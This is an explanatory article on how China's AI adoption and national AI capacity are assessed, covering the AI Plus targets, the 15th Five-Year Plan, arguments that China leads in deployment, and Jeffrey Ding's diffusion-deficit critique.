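# China's AI deployment, state coordination and national AI capacity: how they are measured and assessed

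## What national AI capacity means and how China's policy turned to deployment

National AI capacity is a country's combined ability to build, run and make productive or military use of artificial intelligence (AI). China's capacity is hard to assess. Its government has set targets for how widely people and firms should use AI, and it publishes large figures on progress towards them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the advanced chips used to train and run the best systems. Observers who focus on AI use often reach different conclusions about China's capacity from those who focus on chips.

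### Models, compute, adoption and depth of use

An AI model is a program that a developer trains on text, images or other data until it can produce answers, code or pictures. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, and only a few companies make them. National AI capacity includes the ability to build models and the computing power, or compute, available to train and run them. A developer needs a great deal of compute to train a model, and whoever offers the model to the public needs additional compute to answer each question.

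A country can be strong in models and weak in compute, or the reverse. It may build good models but lack the chips to serve them to all its people. A country can also run good AI that it did not build by using open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the "weights") for anyone with suitable hardware to download and run.

Adoption is whether a person or organisation uses AI at all, and analysts usually report it as a share of a group, such as working-age adults. Depth of use is how far people have built AI into their routine work, as opposed to trying it or using it occasionally. Economists use the word diffusion for the whole process of a technology spreading through an economy after its invention. Some assessors also use it to mean adoption, which often causes confusion.

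The United States ranks first in the world for AI innovation but 21st for adoption, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in the second half of 2025 the country led in AI infrastructure but ranked 24th in use. The adoption ranking comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, 31.3 percent of Americans aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or code. The share was 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 63.4 percent in Singapore, though both are far behind the United States in building frontier models. In the second quarter, the American share rose to 33.0 percent and the country's rank did not change, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*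 (2026), a Chinese news item on Microsoft's next update.

These percentages do not measure depth of use. Microsoft counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, so a person who asked a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who gives it half of each day's work. The Emirates would still rank first if most of its users used AI only occasionally, and the United States could rank well above 21st by depth, or below it. Japan's figures suggest that adoption and depth may be only loosely connected. Japan ranked 48th in adoption in early 2026, yet its developers uploaded 129 percent more code changes than a year earlier to GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code, compared with growth of 78 percent worldwide. Microsoft credits better AI coding tools and better Japanese-language models. The comparison is only suggestive, because it shows growth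 rather than level and the uploads include code that people wrote without AI.

### From the 2017 plan to DeepSeek's R1

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the country's first national AI strategy in July 2017. The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set out three steps. By 2020, China was to keep pace with the most advanced nations in overall AI technology and application. By 2025, some of its technologies and applications were to reach a world-leading level. By 2030, it was to become the world's primary AI innovation centre.

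Each of these steps had a target for industry size. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, and related industries were to pass 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The planners wanted AI in factories, hospitals, cities and farms, and expected wide use there by 2025, but they set no headline target for use. They acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few leading researchers.

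China already had a model for a policy centred on use in "Internet Plus", a strategy the government launched in 2015 to bring offline business online. AI was then only its eleventh sub-item, according to Geopolitechs, a site that covers Chinese technology policy. The government later reused the formula for AI itself, and the phrase "AI Plus" first appeared in the Government Work Report, the premier's yearly statement of priorities, in 2024, according to China's state broadcaster, 中央广播电视总台.

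In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the software. This helped deployment because a bank, hospital or city office could now install a capable Chinese model on its own machines without buying access from the developer. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an expert forum published by Stanford's DigiChina project, Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management interprets the release as a commercial bet. He argues that a company short of compute does well to give its model away and compete on efficiency, and that this happened to serve the state's goals too. AI Plus predates R1, since the phrase was in the work report the year before, but R1 made the policy cheaper to carry out.

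### The AI Plus targets

The State Council completed its main document on AI Plus on 21 August 2025 and published it five days later. It is a set of "opinions", a form of guidance that the cabinet sends to provinces and ministries. The English text used most often is a translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The targets fall in three years:

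- By 2027, broad and deep integration of AI with six key fields, and a penetration rate of over 70 percent for new-generation intelligent terminals, intelligent agents and other applications.
- By 2030, a penetration rate of over 90 percent for the same group, with the "intelligent economy" a major source of China's growth.
- By 2035, full entry into a new stage of intelligent economy and intelligent society.

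Intelligent terminals are devices with built-in AI. The State Council's examples include connected cars, AI smartphones and computers, robots, smart-home devices and wearables. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf.

CSET's translation omits the phrase "and other applications", which leaves the list open in the Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025). It also translates a single Chinese term, 普及率, as "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, so English readers may think these are two different measures. The United States Studies Centre, a think tank in Sydney, found no guidance on how officials should measure the rate.

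The six fields are broader than the word "deployment" might suggest:

- Science and technology: AI models and datasets for research, including research in philosophy and the social sciences.
- Industrial development: AI in design, pilot testing, production and operations, along with farming and services such as finance and logistics.
- Consumption: intelligent assistants, companionship applications and new devices.
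- People's livelihoods: new ways of working, AI in teaching, and assisted diagnosis and health management.
- Governance: city operations, government paperwork, public security and environmental monitoring.
- Global cooperation: open-source technology, help for poorer countries in building up their AI, and a leading role for the United Nations in governing it.

A share of users is a meaningful measure in only some of these fields. One can count the households that own an AI device, but it is far less clear what 70 percent penetration would mean in ecological monitoring or diplomacy. The State Council gave no separate figure for any of the six fields.

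The second half of the opinions keeps the older aims of improving supply, with better models, more data, breakthroughs in AI chips, very large computing clusters and training for specialists. The State Council also asks universities to give students course credit for contributions to open-source projects, and it names the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, as coordinator. KrASIA's *China's roadmap to integrate AI across its economy through 2035*, an analysis adapted from a Chinese technology publication, describes the document as more targeted and systematic than the 2017 plan. That is fair for the choice of fields, but the 2017 plan was clearer on measurement because it gave a sum in yuan, which has a defined unit.

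### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's five-year plans set priorities for the whole government. The outline of the fifteenth plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, came out on 13 March 2026, according to the state's English-language broadcaster, CGTN (2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI in the outline, compared with six in the 2021 plan.

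Most of the content is in three chapters, which cover the supply of computing power, algorithms and data; the use of AI across the economy and government; and rules. A box in the chapter on use repeats the six AI Plus fields and adds details, including AI in power-grid regulation and a proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

The commitment to spread AI is very prominent in the plan's text, but the 70 and 90 percent targets are not among its main indicators. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, lists 20 main indicators, from life expectancy to grain capacity, none of which measures the use of AI. The closest is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which is to rise from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. This target is labelled "anticipatory", which in Chinese planning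 means that it is an expectation rather than a "binding" obligation on officials.

Contributors to the DigiChina forum offer several explanations for China's emphasis on using AI. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at CSET, points to Chinese policymakers' long-standing worry that state universities and institutes, which make a much larger share of the country's research breakthroughs than their counterparts do in the United States, are poorly connected to the companies that know the market. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China points to the export controls. She thinks the state can do little more to speed up chip engineering, but can get more work out of the chips China has by pooling data centres and moving firms onto shared cloud services. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, notes that the planners include artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that American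 laboratories talk of reaching soon, only as something to explore, while their detailed instructions concern AI that already exists.

These three explanations are compatible, and all are interpretations of a text. A plan is good evidence of what officials have been ordered to attempt. Finding out whether people and firms then use AI requires other kinds of evidence, and different bodies hold different parts of it.

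### Who assesses China's AI, and what they can observe

Chinese agencies can question households and factories on a scale that no foreign body could match. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) surveys internet and AI users, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) reports on AI in manufacturing. But these agencies work for the government whose targets their figures track, and official releases often give a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of.

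Government bodies in the United States and Britain have the best view of the models themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government office, and Britain's AI Security Institute both test AI models. They can download open-weight Chinese models and run them on their own machines without the developer's cooperation. These tests measure what a model can do, but not how many people use it or what they use it for. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, draws on testimony and published research to assess the overall competition between the United States and China.

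Think tanks and universities rely mostly on written sources. They translate policy documents, as CSET did with the AI Plus opinions, and search company accounts, procurement notices and academic papers. This is the best way to learn what the state intends and what it pays for. It is less informative about results, because the people who write these documents have reasons to describe success, and unsuccessful projects are documented less.

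Microsoft bases its AI adoption figures on anonymised records of activity on its own platforms, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. Using one method for every country makes the figures easier to compare, but they are least reliable where Microsoft has the least data. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China and that the estimates there are less certain. China is not among the 25 economies in Microsoft's leading table, but because coverage is limited, its absence is weak evidence of low use.

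Two assessors can therefore disagree about China even when each accurately reports the part they can see. Analysts have drawn three main conclusions from this evidence. Some hold that China leads the world in using AI, helped by its industrial base and free domestic models. Others accept that large numbers of Chinese people and firms use AI, but judge most of that use to be shallow, with little effect so far on how work gets done. A third group gives most weight to chips, and expects the shortage of advanced compute to keep China second to the United States however quickly its people adopt AI.

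## The case that China leads in putting AI to use

Those who believe that China leads in using AI generally accept that the best models are American, but they doubt that having the best model will decide much. JPMorganChase, the American bank, says the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting that wide adoption and AI built into physical systems will matter more in the end. The research firm Rhodium Group says in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that American policy debates concentrate on chips, frontier models and cloud computing, which are areas where the United States is strong.

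*Two Loops* (Ngor Luong, 2026), a research paper for the USCC, makes the most detailed argument for China's bet. Luong is a policy analyst on the commission's staff, and the commissioners have not necessarily endorsed the paper. Luong argues that two feedback loops favour China. In the digital loop, cheap open-weight models attract users, and those users improve the models. In the physical loop, AI used in factories, warehouses and robots produces data that rivals cannot easily obtain, and developers use that data to train better AI.

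### The digital loop

The loop starts with low prices. In early 2026, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a combined index of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi cost about $1.20 per million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), compared with $4.81 for GPT-5.2. Because Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, developers could also use it without paying Moonshot.

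Developers then adapt the models they download, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one particular task. They can publish the result, called a derivative, for others to use. Luong gives the example of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, which fine-tuned a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to caption videos. In late 2025 this small model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing AI models.

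Chinese laboratories also build on one another's work. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model to reason like its own R1, and reported that the result beat OpenAI's o1-mini. Neither company had to pay for the other's early training, the most expensive stage. New companies also benefit from releasing free models, because a popular one attracts engineers, investors and customers. MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in 2021, raised $619 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Better models and more companies then attract more users, which continues the cycle.

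Chinese developers have released many more open models than they used to. The research group Epoch AI counted 32 by 2022 and 337 by 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622. The United States still had more, but China's total grew much faster. China's government put the figure at 1,509 in July 2025 and said the country had overtaken the United States. Luong warns that such totals depend heavily on whether each adapted version is counted as a separate model.

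### The physical loop and the limits of export controls

The argument for the physical loop depends on an expected shortage of training data. Epoch AI estimates that leading American companies may run out of high-quality public text for training between 2026 and 2032. If they do, whoever can collect useful data that is not on the internet would have an advantage. Luong thinks China is well placed to do this because it has the world's largest manufacturing base and has already connected much of it with sensors and 5G networks.

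In Luong's account, a manufacturer takes a free base model and fine-tunes it on images from its own production line. The model is small enough to run on modest hardware beside the line, where it checks for defects. Cameras and sensors there record more data, which engineers use to train a better version. That version can take on harder tasks, which produce richer data.

Small models connect the two loops, because the digital loop supplies a growing stock of them and factories provide uses for them. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can handle most of the routine steps in systems of AI agents, at between a tenth and a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. If they are right, much of AI's economic value could come from models far less capable than frontier models.

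The Chinese state has also given firms reasons to keep their data. In 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee named data as a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. In 2023 the government set up a National Data Administration, and the finance ministry issued rules that let companies record qualifying data as assets on their balance sheets.

Luong's main conclusion for American policy is that even if export controls succeed in restricting training, China might still gain an advantage rooted in its industry, because the physical loop needs little computing power. The controls affect the digital loop, since a laboratory with fewer advanced chips will produce weaker base models or produce them later. But a factory that fine-tunes a small model needs far less compute, can use older chips, and already owns the data.

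Chinese factories depend on the laboratories for their base models, so the two are less separate than this suggests. If Chinese laboratories fell far behind, the factories would have to adapt worse models or foreign ones. How much this matters depends on the job. A model that checks metal parts for scratches may already be good enough, whereas a general-purpose robot would probably benefit from every improvement in frontier models.

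### Chan, Choyleva and Rudd

Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, made a broader case to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. He described China's approach as "full-stack", meaning it covers every layer of the technology from chips and data centres to models and applications. In his view, Chinese policymakers regard AI as a general-purpose technology that can improve many industries and services, and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence. He also sees them as competing in several areas at once, including efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world.

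Efficiency helps adoption by lowering the cost of each answer. Chinese laboratories rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model runs for each token. They also use quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model needs less memory. American laboratories use both techniques, but Chan considers them more central to Chinese research, largely because Chinese companies have less compute and less capital.

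Chan says that robot makers in China can draw on parts and skills from related industries, including electric cars, batteries, phones and sensors. He grants that Waymo and Tesla lead the world in self-driving technology and that American firms make the best AI models for robots, but thinks these firms may struggle to manufacture at China's scale. This argument depends on the cost and volume of production, so it would hold even if factory data turned out to be of little use for training. Chan also told the committee that American AI companies earn far more from their models than Chinese ones, and that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute mattered.

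The economist Diana Choyleva argues in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain it* that AI can spread through an economy without the world's best chips, as long as there is a large and dependable supply of chips good enough for vehicles, machines and other equipment. Cheap models also help. By Artificial Analysis's estimate, DeepSeek's V4-Flash costs about $0.03 per benchmark test, compared with $3.16 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. As an example of the resulting uses, Choyleva describes a robot on a pig farm in Hebei that finds the right spot near a pig's tail and gives a vaccine without a needle, with a success rate of 93.3 percent.

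Choyleva also argues that controls are harder to enforce against widespread AI use than against frontier development. Only a few companies design frontier chips or make the tools to produce them, so Washington knows where to apply pressure. AI that has spread through an economy uses a much longer list of ordinary equipment, and blocking all of it gets harder as Chinese substitutes improve. Even so, she writes that the controls have raised China's costs and almost certainly delayed it at the frontier.

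Her "good enough" argument is more convincing for small models inside machines than for large models that companies offer online. Choyleva herself reports that demand for Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly exhausted the company's computing capacity within 48 hours of the model's launch in July 2026. Moonshot can let customers run an open-weight model on their own hardware, but then the customers need the chips.

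Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, made the boldest claim when he told a conference in October 2026 that China was many steps ahead in applying AI to the real economy. A *Foreign Affairs* article, which the news site Minval Politika published in Russian, reports the remark and disputes it. In an earlier lecture at the Australian National University, Rudd described AI-driven productivity as a way for China to "leapfrog the West", according to Country News' *Former PM warns of China leapfrogging the US with AI*. But in a September conversation covered in The Straits Times' *What the West misses when it judges China's dogged AI pursuit*, he called China's reliance on state-led investment and exports unsustainable.

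Rudd's view has support in business. In a November 2026 interview reported in NDTV's *US vs China AI War*, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said China seemed to be ahead in everyday uses of AI such as customer service. He put China about six months ahead in open-weight models and the United States ahead in the underlying science. Both men know the subject well, but these are opinions about how much China uses AI, not measurements.

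### What downloads, derivatives and tokens measure

The most solid figures for this case concern open models. Luong reports that Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025, by the count of the ATOM Project, which campaigns for open American models. By the end of that year, Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on the site, more than any Western model family. The largest figure is an official one from Wang Weiming of the MIIT, who said in July 2026 that cumulative global downloads of Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported his statement without explaining how the ministry counted the downloads.

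Ten billion is more than the number of people on Earth, so the total must include many repeat downloads. A company may download the same model every time it sets up a new server. A download shows only that someone obtained the files, and it counts the same whether that person deleted them the same day or used them to serve a million customers.

Publishing a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model, so it is better evidence that someone worked with the model. A derivative is not always an improvement, however, because the Hugging Face counts that Luong uses include compressed copies, merged models and second-hand adaptations as well as original fine-tuning. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model in August 2026. In a little over a month, developers downloaded it more than 1.4 million times but published only about 80 derivatives, according to a *Foreign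 Policy* article that Minval Politika published in Russian. Most of the derivatives made the model faster or let it run on weaker servers. These changes help the model spread but give Zhipu little it can use to build a more capable successor. Some firms will also have adapted GLM-5.3 privately, and no public count includes their work.

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, counts the tokens it routes. This measures use more directly than downloads do, because a model can be downloaded and never run. In mid-September 2026, seven of OpenRouter's nine most popular models were Chinese, according to the same article. But the service suits developers who like to compare prices and switch between models, and they are more likely than most to choose a cheap one. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or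 Anthropic, and factories that run Qwen on their own machines. The ranking also doesn't show each model's share of traffic, so the other two models could in principle carry more than the seven Chinese ones combined.

Website visits, unlike downloads, favor American models. Luong cites a RAND study in which American models received 93 percent of worldwide visits to the sites of leading American and Chinese language models in August 2025. That December, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek had 451 million, according to AICPB, a Chinese firm that ranks AI products. These figures are also biased, because they miss much of the use inside apps, and Chinese products mostly serve the home market. Together with the download figures, they suggest that Chinese models are popular with developers who build their own systems, while the public outside China mostly uses American chatbots.

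All of these numbers have a larger weakness as evidence that China leads in putting AI to use. China restricts access to Hugging Face, and Alibaba opened a domestic alternative, ModelScope, in 2022, so Hugging Face downloads probably come largely from other countries. They are good evidence that foreigners like Chinese models but poor evidence of how much Chinese offices and factories use AI. Luong also cites a Microsoft estimate, based on limited data for China, that a smaller share of people used AI there than in the United States in late 2025. Showing that China leads in domestic use would require surveys of firms and evidence from inside workplaces.

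### Whether factory data improves models

One could test whether the physical loop works by checking whether a model retrained on data from its own use performs better than the previous version, and whether the gains continue over several rounds. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspects products using images from 5G cameras. Equipment repair rates fell by 20 percent, and the factory saves more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

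The case shows that AI can save a factory money. It does not show that the loop works, because Luong gives no figures for the model's accuracy before and after retraining, and the whole saving could have come from the first installation. The *Foreign Policy* article, citing a congressional commission, uses what appears to be the same factory as its example of industrial data in use, so the two accounts probably amount to one example.

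Fine-tuning on relevant examples is a standard way to improve a model at a narrow task, so images from a production line very likely help a model inspect that line. It is more doubtful that better inspection in one factory leads to an advantage for the whole country. Pictures of one firm's circuit boards will not do much to help another firm inspect shoes. Luong counts it as a strength that such data is proprietary, since American rivals cannot get it, but other Chinese companies cannot get it either unless its owner agrees to share. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (another name for Zhipu), wrote in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered", and called this a leading obstacle to better models.

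Robotics is a partial exception, because the Chinese robot makers AgiBot and Fourier have published training data for anyone to use. But Chan reports that local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for robots. Governments would have less reason to do this if robots already at work were supplying enough data. Foreign manufacturers can also download the same Chinese base models and fine-tune them on data from their own plants. China's advantage would then come from having more factories and more firms willing to try, which is real but less exclusive than the loop implies.

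### Strategy or adaptation to scarcity

Luong says it is an open question whether China chose this approach or adapted to a shortage of chips. John Thornhill wrote in *The US may be running the wrong AI race* in December 2025 that China was partly making the best of its constraints. The head of Baidu has similarly said that Chinese companies probably cannot match what Google and OpenAI invest in training, but are closer to the applications. A writer in American Affairs, a policy journal, urges American readers to consider another possibility, that the Chinese state sincerely believes most of AI's benefits will come from open models and applications, and may be right.

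The timing fits both explanations. The Internet Plus strategy and the 2017 AI plan came years before the chip controls of October 2022, so officials wanted wide use of AI before they had to worry about a shortage of chips. But Chinese open models first outnumbered closed ones in 2023, by Epoch AI's count, just after the controls began. That was also the year after ChatGPT appeared, when laboratories everywhere were releasing more models.

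China's strategy could still succeed even if it began because chips were scarce. The reason for Chinese laboratories' openness matters more for predicting what they would do if they obtained all the chips they wanted. If scarcity explains their openness, they might use the new compute to train frontier models and stop giving their best models away, and the digital loop would lose its supply of free base models. Meta provides a precedent for such a change. It was the leading American developer of open-weight models, but by late 2025 it was reportedly planning to keep its next major model closed, partly because Chinese laboratories had used its earlier ones to catch up.

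## The case that China's AI use is wide but shallow

Kevin Rudd claims that China is many steps ahead in applying AI. Some critics accept the evidence that many Chinese offices, hospitals and consumers have taken up AI, but they doubt that it has spread far into routine work and think the United States is better placed to get it there. Their view draws largely on a theory that Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, had set out by early 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release.

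### Ding's theory of the diffusion deficit

In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues that debates over whether China will overtake the United States focus on innovation and should give more weight to diffusion. Innovation capacity is a state's ability to produce inventions that are new to the world. Diffusion capacity is its ability to spread inventions through its economy, wherever they came from.

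General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, the internet and AI, add little to a country's output while only their inventors use them. The large gains come later, when firms in many other industries have changed how they work to take advantage of the technology. By then the inventing country may have lost its head start, because knowledge crosses borders. In his testimony to the USCC, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) cites an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in high-income countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. He also cites a study that found that research spending and patenting, two standard measures of innovation, tracked later changes in productivity less closely than did measures of how widely information about new products and processes circulated.

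Ding limits his claim to the power a country gains over its rivals by growing faster than they do for decades. He told the commission that his findings have less bearing on prestige, control of supply chains or military power, where being first may matter more. This limit is important because national AI capacity includes military use. But Ding adds that an army can also be first to field an advanced system and then slow to spread it through its units.

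Innovation capacity and diffusion capacity usually go together, because the country that pioneers a method has a head start in using it and some of the know-how is hard to learn from a distance. But adoption also depends on trade, workers' skills and institutions that help technology move between organisations, and latecomers sometimes adopt faster than pioneers. Ding says a state has a "diffusion deficit" when its innovation capacity is strong and its diffusion capacity is weak. Such a state is less likely to sustain its rise than one would expect from its inventions.

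One of Ding's historical cases is the Soviet Union. It put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, but its growth slowed badly in the 1970s. Ding argues that observers who judged the country by its innovations overestimated its scientific and technological strength, and that attention to diffusion would have corrected them. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on Chinese technology, he discusses how decentralised systems helped the United States win the Cold War. The comparison with China is imperfect by Ding's own criteria, because he lists openness to trade among the things that speed adoption, and China trades with the world far more than the Soviet Union ever did.

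### How Ding measured China's deficit

Ding took his figures from the 2020 edition of the Global Innovation Index, which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, publishes every year. The index ranks countries on dozens of indicators. Ding sorted some of these into an innovation group, which includes the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, and a diffusion group, which includes the strength of links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's rankings within each group.

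| Average ranking in the 2020 index | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China's average ranking was close to that of the United States on innovation and about 20 places lower on diffusion. These figures average China's rankings on individual indicators and don't give its overall place among countries, though people often round them and call China the world's 14th-best innovator and 47th-best adopter. A country that ranked tenth on every indicator would average 10, but could still come first overall if every other country did well on some indicators and badly on others. China could therefore have placed better than 47th among adopters in 2020.

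The United States also ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, by 15 places compared with China's 33. So even the country Ding treats as a model of adoption has a modest deficit by this method, and the case against China depends on the size of its gap. Income probably explains some of that gap. Rich countries tend to have better-trained workers and better-equipped firms, and China was a middle-income country in 2020. It may have adopted technology about as well as other countries at its income level while being unusually good at research.

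For the use of digital technology, Ding cited an index from the International Telecommunication Union, another United Nations agency, in which China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. He accepted that China had deployed mobile payments and high-speed rail on a huge scale, but regarded these as exceptions because Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial software, smart sensors and industrial robots.

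### The *Foreign Affairs* argument

The *Foreign Affairs* article that disputes Rudd's claim, which Minval published in Russian, applies similar reasoning to generative AI. It concludes more bluntly that the United States holds the decisive advantage in adoption and will probably keep it for the foreseeable future. Chinese hospitals, state firms and local governments rushed to install DeepSeek's model in early 2025, but according to the article, most ran it on stand-alone machines without connecting it to their existing software. Enthusiasm for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, similarly faded in 2026. The article attributes the American advantage partly to its higher level of economic development and partly to three weaknesses in China.

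The first weakness is in cloud computing and business software. American firms are on average more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud services, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. In a 2022 index of cloud services in 76 countries, the United States came 17th and China was in the bottom half. This matters most for small firms, which rarely have staff who can install an open-weight model and keep it secure, and so are more likely to get AI as a new feature in software they already rent. Firms that rent no software have to get AI another way. This mechanism is plausible and is a good reason to doubt that free models alone will bring AI into small Chinese businesses.

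The second is the connection between universities and industry, which links researchers who can build new products with companies that can sell them. From 2015 to 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many AI papers as Chinese researchers with at least one author from a university and one from a company. Intellectual property protection is weak in China, so universities there are wary of such partnerships because they fear losing the rights to their inventions. American universities have had patent guarantees since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. In 2019 Xinhua, China's state news agency, listed the lack of technical exchange between universities and industry among five weaknesses in the country's supply of AI talent.

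The article extends this argument to teaching. China awarded about 50,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2022, compared with about 34,000 in the United States, but large numbers help less if the training is poor. The article measures quality by counting the universities with at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference. In 2023–24, China had 38 such universities and the United States had 150.

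This test is a weak measure of links with industry, since a professor can publish at a conference without working with a company. It is also a crude measure of teaching, because a university with one published researcher counts the same as a university with two hundred. A country that concentrates its AI research in a few dozen large institutions will therefore score badly even if those institutions train many engineers. The test is a better measure of how widely AI expertise has spread among universities. On that point it supports the article, because a provincial manufacturer is more likely to recruit from a nearby college than from Tsinghua.

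The trend is more favourable to China. When Ding ran the same test on data from 2020–21, he counted 29 Chinese universities and 159 American ones, a ratio of more than five to one in America's favour. About three years later, the ratio was slightly under four to one. China's education ministry approved an undergraduate major in AI only in 2018, and Ding told the USCC in 2023 that it was too early to judge such efforts.

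Ding's testimony also contains the comparison of joint papers and the Xinhua list. The article and the testimony agree on university links largely because they use the same evidence, so they should not count as two separate sources of support. Ben Murphy's point in the DigiChina forum about the distance between state research institutes and the market provides support that is more independent.

The third weakness is central planning. The best uses of AI are still unknown, so officials who set priorities for it may send money to the wrong places. The article gives the example of "global cooperation", one of the six fields of AI Plus. Local governments that followed the plan strictly might move resources there from health care, where AI has already proved useful. Beijing's preference for state-owned firms and chosen national champions adds to the problem, because it sustains products that other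 companies have little interest in buying and that competition would have eliminated.

The example is weak because it is hypothetical and because AI Plus also covers health care, so a mayor who follows the plan has as much reason to equip a clinic as to pursue diplomacy. The point about protected products is more serious. If officials buy AI to meet a target, a supplier can do well selling products no private firm would choose, and the official adoption figures would still rise.

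### *The Economist*'s reply to Ding

*The Economist* had already answered Ding in 2025, in an article that the Indian newspaper Mint republished. The magazine agrees with him that the spread of a technology matters more than its invention, and acknowledges a growing consensus that America will adopt AI faster. The United States scores 20 percent higher than China on the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness. Goldman Sachs predicts that 30 percent of Chinese firms will have adopted AI by 2030, compared with 40 percent of American ones.

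But *The Economist* thinks the American advantage is less clear than many people assume. It mainly cites China's rise to 32nd in the world for technological diffusion on WIPO's latest figures, up 15 places from 2020. The magazine does not explain its method, but the implied 2020 rank of 47th matches Ding's figure, so it probably repeated his calculation with newer data. If so, China's average would have come within about five places of the American figure for 2020. WIPO revises its indicators between editions, so some of the rise may come from those revisions.

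A rise this large would be a problem for Ding's forecast even if part of the increase is an artefact. He expected the deficit to hold China back over the long run, which it can do only if it lasts. If China can close most of the gap in a few years, its 2020 position was a poor guide to its future.

*The Economist* also argues that Chinese consumers encounter more sophisticated technology in daily life than American ones do, from electric cars and QR-code payments to robots that deliver room service. In an Ipsos poll, 81 percent of Chinese respondents said they knew which types of product use AI, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Most Chinese chatbots are free, and the magazine reports that Chinese consumers seem happy to hand over personal data for convenience. All this may well help AI reach many people quickly, but it does not refute Ding's claim about businesses, because he had already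 granted that China is good at deploying consumer technology.

*The Economist*'s point about prices has more force against the *Foreign Affairs* article. The magazine accepts that China's market for business software is about a tenth the size of America's, and quotes the president of the technology company Tencent calling it "not really that vibrant". But Chinese cloud companies have been in a price war, and in 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao chatbot until it was 99 percent cheaper than ChatGPT. Comparing spending therefore makes Chinese use look smaller than it is. It is hard to say how much smaller, because low prices can also mean that customers do not value the product enough to pay more.

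According to the magazine, AI adoption in China appears strongest in government, consumer technology and manufacturing. One estimate attributes about half of the demand for DeepSeek's model to the state. Manufacturing received 43 percent of Chinese venture capital for AI in 2024, compared with 3 percent of American, though these are shares of very different totals. Manufacturing is a large part of China's economy, so success there would have a large effect. But the pattern also fits Ding's theory that a general-purpose technology delivers its full benefit only when it spreads across many industries, including the shops, law firms and logistics companies that buy little software in China.

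### Whether older indicators predict the spread of generative AI

Most of the measures in this dispute predate ChatGPT, which appeared at the end of November 2022, yet they are supposed to predict how such technology will spread. The telecommunication index dates from 2017, the joint papers from 2015 to 2019, Ding's rankings from 2020 and the cloud index from 2022. Of the main indicators, only the later count of universities and *The Economist*'s updated ranking are more recent.

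In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding defends the use of such evidence. He expects China to adopt AI slowly, partly because it adopted earlier information technology slowly, and partly because of regulation and a shortage of skilled workers. The earlier delay is likely to matter because AI systems depend on digital data. A system that helps a hospital plan treatment needs digital patient records, and one that forecasts a shop's orders needs its sales data. An organisation that still keeps these on paper must first digitise them, as its American counterpart did ten or twenty years ago.

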